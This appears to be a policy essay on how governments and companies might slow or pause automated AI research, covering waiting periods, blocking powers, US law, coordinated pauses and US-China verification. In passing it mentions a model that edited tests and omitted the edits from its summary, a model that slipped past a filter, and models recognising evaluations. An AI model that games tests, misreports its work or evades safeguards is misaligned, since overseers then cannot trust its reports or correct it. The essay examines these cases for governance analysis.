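The comparison with AI is imperfect, because deaths are easy to count and the two groups of patients differ only by chance and treatment. Nobody can run the same company both with and without the suspect model. But the company in the opening example could have agreed with its committee beforehand to suspend the model's research work if the model's summary left out any edited test. The committee would then have spent the nine days looking for the cause instead of arguing about whether the edits were serious enough to justify a suspension.

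Pfizer also knew that the US Food and Drug Administration would eventually see the deaths and decide whether the company could sell the drug, so it had little to gain by ignoring the committee. A company that uses a model only for its own research needs no such approval, so advice alone would probably influence it less. To get the same result, the company would have to write the committee's power to stop the work into its charter, where the executives could not remove it on their own.

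## Should governments decide, alone or together?

Proposals for regulating AI research range from a right to be told what a company is doing to an outright ban. For example, a government could create an agency with power over AI research similar to the Food and Drug Administration's power over drugs.

### Four degrees of public power

The weakest power is a right to information. In the opening example, the company would tell officials that its model had edited tests and that the company planned to continue. Officials could then only advise or warn it. The state laws now in force mostly grant only this power.

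A waiting period is stronger. The company must hold off for a fixed time, but can then go ahead without having to persuade anyone. Under US merger law, for example, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Officials can lengthen the wait by demanding more documents, but they have to go to court to stop the merger.

A power to block lets officials stop a particular step, such as a training run. The company may proceed unless officials act, so they have to notice the problem in time.

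Under prior approval, the company can't proceed until officials agree, as with new drugs. Officials also have the last word under a power to block, but the company can proceed if they do nothing. An overworked agency would therefore let most things through if it had to block them, and hold most things up if it had to approve them. With nine days left before the next training run, that could determine whether the run goes ahead on schedule.

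### Where the proposals fall

Most of the Institute for Progress's recommendations are among the weaker options for government involvement. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 measures meant to be useful even if the dangers turn out to be small. Congress would require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would receive at least $84 million a year and write guidelines on rapid improvement.

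Fist and colleagues also give "pacing", a word many people now use loosely, a conditional meaning. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would get incentives, well short of an order to stop, to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI.

Dario Amodei's position became stronger during 2026. In June, he compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed compulsory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's accompanying framework included fines tied to worldwide revenue. But the blocking power applied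 mainly to releases, and a company may never release the model that does its research.

His November plan closed much of this gap. Under it, the government could also block training and internal use, and companies would have to assess the risks each time they began either one. He added the 60-to-90-day wait. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds that companies couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety. The essay gives no values for these thresholds, so nobody can yet tell when, if ever, the rule would stop a model.

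Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed capability limits for the industry but left open whether a public body would enforce them. The limits would amount to prior approval only if one did. If the developer judged its own safeguards, the government would have no power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in the framework that OpenAI published in June. OpenAI had worked out the part that overrides state laws far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest depended on.

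The most far-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist, Common Dreams reports. An advantage of a ban is that a company can't talk an official into an exception. But superintelligence is hard to recognise before someone has built it, so the temporary pause would probably matter sooner than the permanent ban.

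| Proposal | Strongest public power | Internal research |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, August 2026 | Information and guidelines | Yes, through disclosure |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Blocking a release | Tested, but not clearly blockable |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Waiting period and blocking | Yes |
| Altman and Brockman | Approval at set levels, if a public body judges | Depends on the levels |
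| Casar and Sanders | Ban, with a temporary pause | Yes, for advanced development |

### What US law already allows

In September President Trump said the government could already deal with dangerous AI under existing law, including the Defense Production Act (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence. Nobody has tested it against a frontier model, and it was due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

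Title I of the act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, make companies accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". A memorandum by the Institute for Law & AI describes two ways the government could use these powers to control AI. It could allocate chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order a company that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models, which would come close to ordering a pause. The institute calls this approach unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it is unlikely.

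A court might well reject this use of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Under the major questions doctrine, judges are also sceptical when the executive claims vast authority from vague wording. The Supreme Court used that doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog adds that Congress meant the act to increase factory production, and the government would be using it to restrict data centres' output. That seems to me the most natural objection for a company's lawyers to raise, though the act's wording is broad enough that they could lose.

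The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions during a national emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad, and a Californian company's own research does not easily fit that description. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, think courts would probably reject both this act and the Communications Act of 1934 as grounds for compulsory vetting. They also consider the Defense Production Act's power to collect information a poor fit. President Biden used that power in a 2023 order to require reports on AI testing, and President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

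Export controls have worked better in practice. Under US rules, showing a controlled item to a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens in the United States, which is how the Commerce Department's June 2026 order could apply inside Anthropic. But export controls would not necessarily stop automated research, because a company that could restrict access by nationality could continue with American researchers.

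Governments can use even a doubtful power as a threat. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials therefore had something close to the power to approve releases in advance, without a statute, a published standard or a hearing.

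The government may also want the wrong kind of retraining. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude on the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic was refusing to allow its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks an order to train the safeguards out of Claude would be harder to defend than a demand for the existing model on new terms, because a retrained Claude looks like a new product. Any law that lets officials order retraining should allow it only to correct a danger.

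### How a waiting period would run

Amodei's wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. For 60 to 90 days, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable.

The waiting period could start when the company files a complete notice, as in merger law. This would work better than starting it at the end of training, because training has no clear end. A company may follow pretraining with months of reinforcement learning and then train the model further while using it. If the waiting period started after pretraining, much of it could pass before the model was good at research. The notice could include a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so that inspectors could tell if the company changed the model later.

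The word "significantly" also creates a loophole, because a company could make ten small improvements and claim that none of them was significant. To prevent this, the law could require each model to be compared with the last one that completed the full waiting period.

Amodei would let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. This would fix the main weakness of Anthropic's 14-day rule, which expires regardless of the test results. But an agency that can extend the wait indefinitely has, in effect, the power to block. Congress would need to specify what evidence justifies an extension and how a company can appeal.

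Safety work could be exempt from the wait, because a new model may be the best tool for studying its own faults. But some capability research can pass as safety research, so the company could be required to list exempt projects in advance and run them on separate computers. It could also need an embedded evaluator's approval to use any of their results in the next model before the wait ended.

A company could evade the law by training an older model on the new one's answers and using that instead, or by giving the work to a contractor abroad. It could also release the new model to the public, which would let researchers at every rival use it unless the law covered them too. Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders could audit even Anthropic's short wait, and auditing a whole industry would be harder. Evaluators would need records of what each model had worked on, as well as the date someone gave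 permission.

A simple calculation shows what the wait buys. Suppose a successor needs 80 days of research at the new model's speed, and the company uses its older model during a 60-day wait. If the older model is half as fast, it does 30 days' worth of work in that time. Another 50 days remain, so the successor arrives after 110 days instead of 80. If the older model is 80% as fast, only 32 days remain and the successor arrives after 92. In general,

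added delay = (1 − s) × W,

where W is the length of the wait and s is the older model's speed as a share of the new one's. (This holds if the older model can't finish the job before the wait ends.) The wait therefore slows a company most when a new model is a big leap over the last one, which is when caution is most useful.

Using a fuller model, Lifland estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. On Lifland's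 estimates, the wait Amodei now proposes would provide only a small part of that time. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, also called the proposed waits "too fast".

The wait might not help the company in the opening example. Its suspect model is already in use, and retraining would probably not make it significantly more capable, so the model could return to research the same day. Making every retrained model wait would fix this but would also discourage companies from retraining, so a power to block suits this case better.

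### Do officials know enough, and whom would they serve?

Dean Ball, one of the two critics of compulsory vetting above, opposed binding safety standards for automated research in February, largely because he doubted that policymakers could design them. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he accepted that the current arrangement relies on trusting the companies. His doubt about policymakers is reasonable, because the $84 million that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the first nine months of 2026.

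However, governments can acquire the expertise. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Mythos and found that it could carry out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Some rules also require less expertise than others. Officials can check fairly easily that a company waited 60 days, but even the companies can't yet judge well whether a model's alignment is good enough to justify a training run.

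Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this second kind of decision will produce "safety-washing or regulatory capture". If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, they argue, companies will carry on as before with official approval. Their colleagues prefer to cap the computing power companies may spend on AI research. A cap is much easier to measure, but it also restricts harmless research, and a company could partly make up for it by using its chips more efficiently. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which address the danger directly but depend on tests that models increasingly recognise.

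Capture could also happen while Congress is writing the law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked Amodei's November essay but said that Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes a fair test of Anthropic's position, which is to write the strong bill that the essay describes and see whether the company supports it.

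thezvi worries that companies could game compulsory risk reports, and asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. Lifland admits that officials would face contested judgement calls, but still wants them to have the power to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

### Political misuse and the power of the state

A president with the power to stop a model could use it to reward friends and punish critics. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the June order against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But at the time, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". The administration later refused to publish its framework for new models, so the public might never find out if officials abused it. The think tank imagines officials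 giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back one company's model while a favoured rival released its own.

The concern is larger for automated research than for an ordinary product. If AI soon makes its owner much more powerful, an agency that decides which company may continue also helps decide who gets that power. Amodei warns in his June essay that a government could use advanced AI to entrench itself through automated weapons and surveillance. Officials might also stop a company from using a model and then want it for themselves.

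The think tank proposes compulsory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps letting Congress override the president. It would also help if a stop lapsed after a few weeks unless a court confirmed it, and if the agency that can stop a model had no power to use it, change its answers or choose who receives it. A power only to stop models is harder to abuse than a power to direct them, though a hostile official could still ruin a company with repeated delays.

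These safeguards take time, which is a serious objection when models arrive a few weeks apart. They could apply after an emergency stop instead of before it, since a court can end a mistaken stop.

### What the Trump administration wants

The administration's actions have often not matched its words. In May, about three hours before the ceremony, Trump called off the signing of an order on early government access to frontier models, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China, according to Lawfare. David Sacks had reportedly warned him that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

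In June, Trump signed an order that invited companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Haug Partners, a law firm, quotes a White House post that reads "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The firm doubts that the president could compel companies to take part without new legislation. Ten days after the order, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic.

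In September the administration favored relying on existing law and a voluntary accord. There is no clear sign that it has changed its position since the November elections, which Common Dreams, a progressive outlet, described as a landslide for the Democrats. A new Congress could hold hearings on the unpublished framework or take up the Casar and Sanders bill, but Trump can veto legislation and will control the executive branch for two more years.

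Even a willing Congress might be slow. It passed its main auditing reform about eight months after Enron collapsed, and agencies then had to write the detailed rules. Congress has moved much faster in some emergencies, but a law written within days of a disaster would probably be worse.

### Losing ground to China

A national rule would weaken one excuse for continuing. If every American frontier company had to wait 90 days, none could say that waiting would let another American company take the lead, though they could still say that it would help Chinese companies.

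Amodei thinks the US can take reasonable precautions if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. Lifland agrees that the lead gives the US some time for precautions, but argues that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the lead could last. He would pause automated research in the US as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the Americans were serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing.

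Pausing first is risky because it gives up some of the lead before China has agreed to anything. A 90-day wait is much less risky. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best American ones by a little over four months, so by that estimate a two-month delay would use up roughly half the gap. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because followers copy the leader and would have less to copy if the leader slowed down.

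The case against acting alone gets much stronger as the pause gets longer. The US can choose to wait two or three months on its own, but a pause of several years would need China's agreement.

### Companies pausing together

GovAI's *Coordinated Pausing*, the 2023 paper that suggested a shared auditor, sets out how developers could stop together. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
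2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume only after they meet agreed safety thresholds.

A company can't achieve the third step alone. Under it, after an OpenAI model in training slipped past a filter on 20 September, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop similar training runs until they knew whether their own models would do the same. But a developer might hesitate to report a failure if doing so would stop the whole industry, and its rivals would argue about which of their projects counted as related.

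The paper describes four versions: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, a contract among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. The first three may be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and an agreement to stop improving a product looks like a clear example. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. That agreement harmed the public, so regulators are right to be suspicious of such deals.

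A good motive isn't a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that if that much competition was dangerous, it was up to Congress to make an exception. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would face less legal risk if they agreed on a common test and each decided separately how to respond to a failure, but the scheme would lose much of its appeal.

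Amodei accepts that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. The Defense Production Act may provide that support. Section 708 gives companies a defence against antitrust suits over actions they take under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved, and the Institute for Law & AI's memorandum mentions agreements to pause or to set a pace for larger training runs. Unlike most of the act, section 708 has no expiry date.

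In June 2026 Trump invoked this part of the act so that weapons makers could work together on shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* explains that the agreements allow cooperation that might otherwise count as anti-competitive. They took nine months to prepare, so AI companies that want to be able to pause together in an emergency need to draft their agreement well in advance. They would also need a president willing to approve it.

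### The employees' letter and an international body

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown.

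Fist and colleagues rightly point out that the letter's request could cover many different policies, and that the letter doesn't justify its main claims that companies are close to full automation and that this would be dangerous. The signatures are still useful evidence, because many signatories would lose money if their companies slowed down, and they see more of the work than outsiders do. But the signatures don't show that most employees agree.

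Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested permanent international institutions. In public remarks in 2025 he described a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to monitor unsafe projects. He also described a body like a technical United Nations, which would have a say in how countries used AI systems. The monitoring agency could also set common standards, so that a failed test would mean the same thing in California and Beijing.

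The nuclear comparison shows how much governments would have to agree on before an international agency could stop AI research. The IAEA can report that a country has broken its obligations, but it can't stop a reactor by force, and it depends on states for access. An AI agency would oversee something easier to copy and harder to detect than uranium. It would do best to start with standards and inspections, which countries could accept before deciding whether to give anyone the power to stop their research.

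### The talks between the US and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. Neither measure limits what a country may train, but the channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack.

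A fuller deal would look more like the one in Amodei's September essay. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, that deal would ban some uses, such as designing biological weapons, require safety tests before release, and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei would also keep restricting China's access to chips, which gives the US leverage but gives China a reason to distrust the offer. The US could ease some restrictions in return for inspections and a slower pace. But China might take the chips and evade the inspections, so the US would want to ease the restrictions in stages.

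Fist and colleagues recommend using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid improvement and to prepare ways of checking compliance. These steps are modest enough that both governments might agree to them while they still distrust each other.

### What a joint pause would have to verify

Each side would need good evidence on several points:

- **Where the chips are.** Inspectors need a nearly complete count of large computing clusters, because a hidden one could run the forbidden research.
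- **What the chips are doing.** A large pretraining run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. AI agents doing research look much more like ordinary customers' use.
- **Which models are doing it.** A waiting period means nothing unless inspectors can tell a new model from an old one.
- **What happens in exempt work.** Inspectors would have to check safety research without copying secrets that help a rival.

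Missile treaties were easier to verify than limits on AI research would be, because an AI research project may produce nothing larger than a file. From 1988, American inspectors stood at the gates of a Soviet missile factory and checked what came out.

Random checks could do a good deal if the records are complete. Suppose inspectors examine 300 computing jobs chosen at random. If 1% of all jobs break the rules, the chance of finding at least one is

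1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

If only one job in 10,000 breaks the rules, the chance of detecting a violation is about 3%. Sampling would probably expose a large programme of forbidden research but miss a single experiment. That may be acceptable, since one experiment gives a country little advantage. Sampling would find nothing in a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

Inspectors also have to be quick. If AI has doubled the pace of research, a country that cheats for eight weeks makes as much progress as it used to make in sixteen, which is more than the usual gap between American frontier companies. Other countries must discover the cheating and respond before the lead is too large to close.

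Much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to form a consortium to develop it, with prizes, hardware for experiments, and one data centre built so that outsiders can verify everything that happens there. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. Companies and governments could begin all of this without agreeing to pause.

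Until those tools work, a joint pause on very large training runs would be easier to verify than one on automated research. But pausing only those runs would gain less time, because research could continue, as it will at Anthropic until January.
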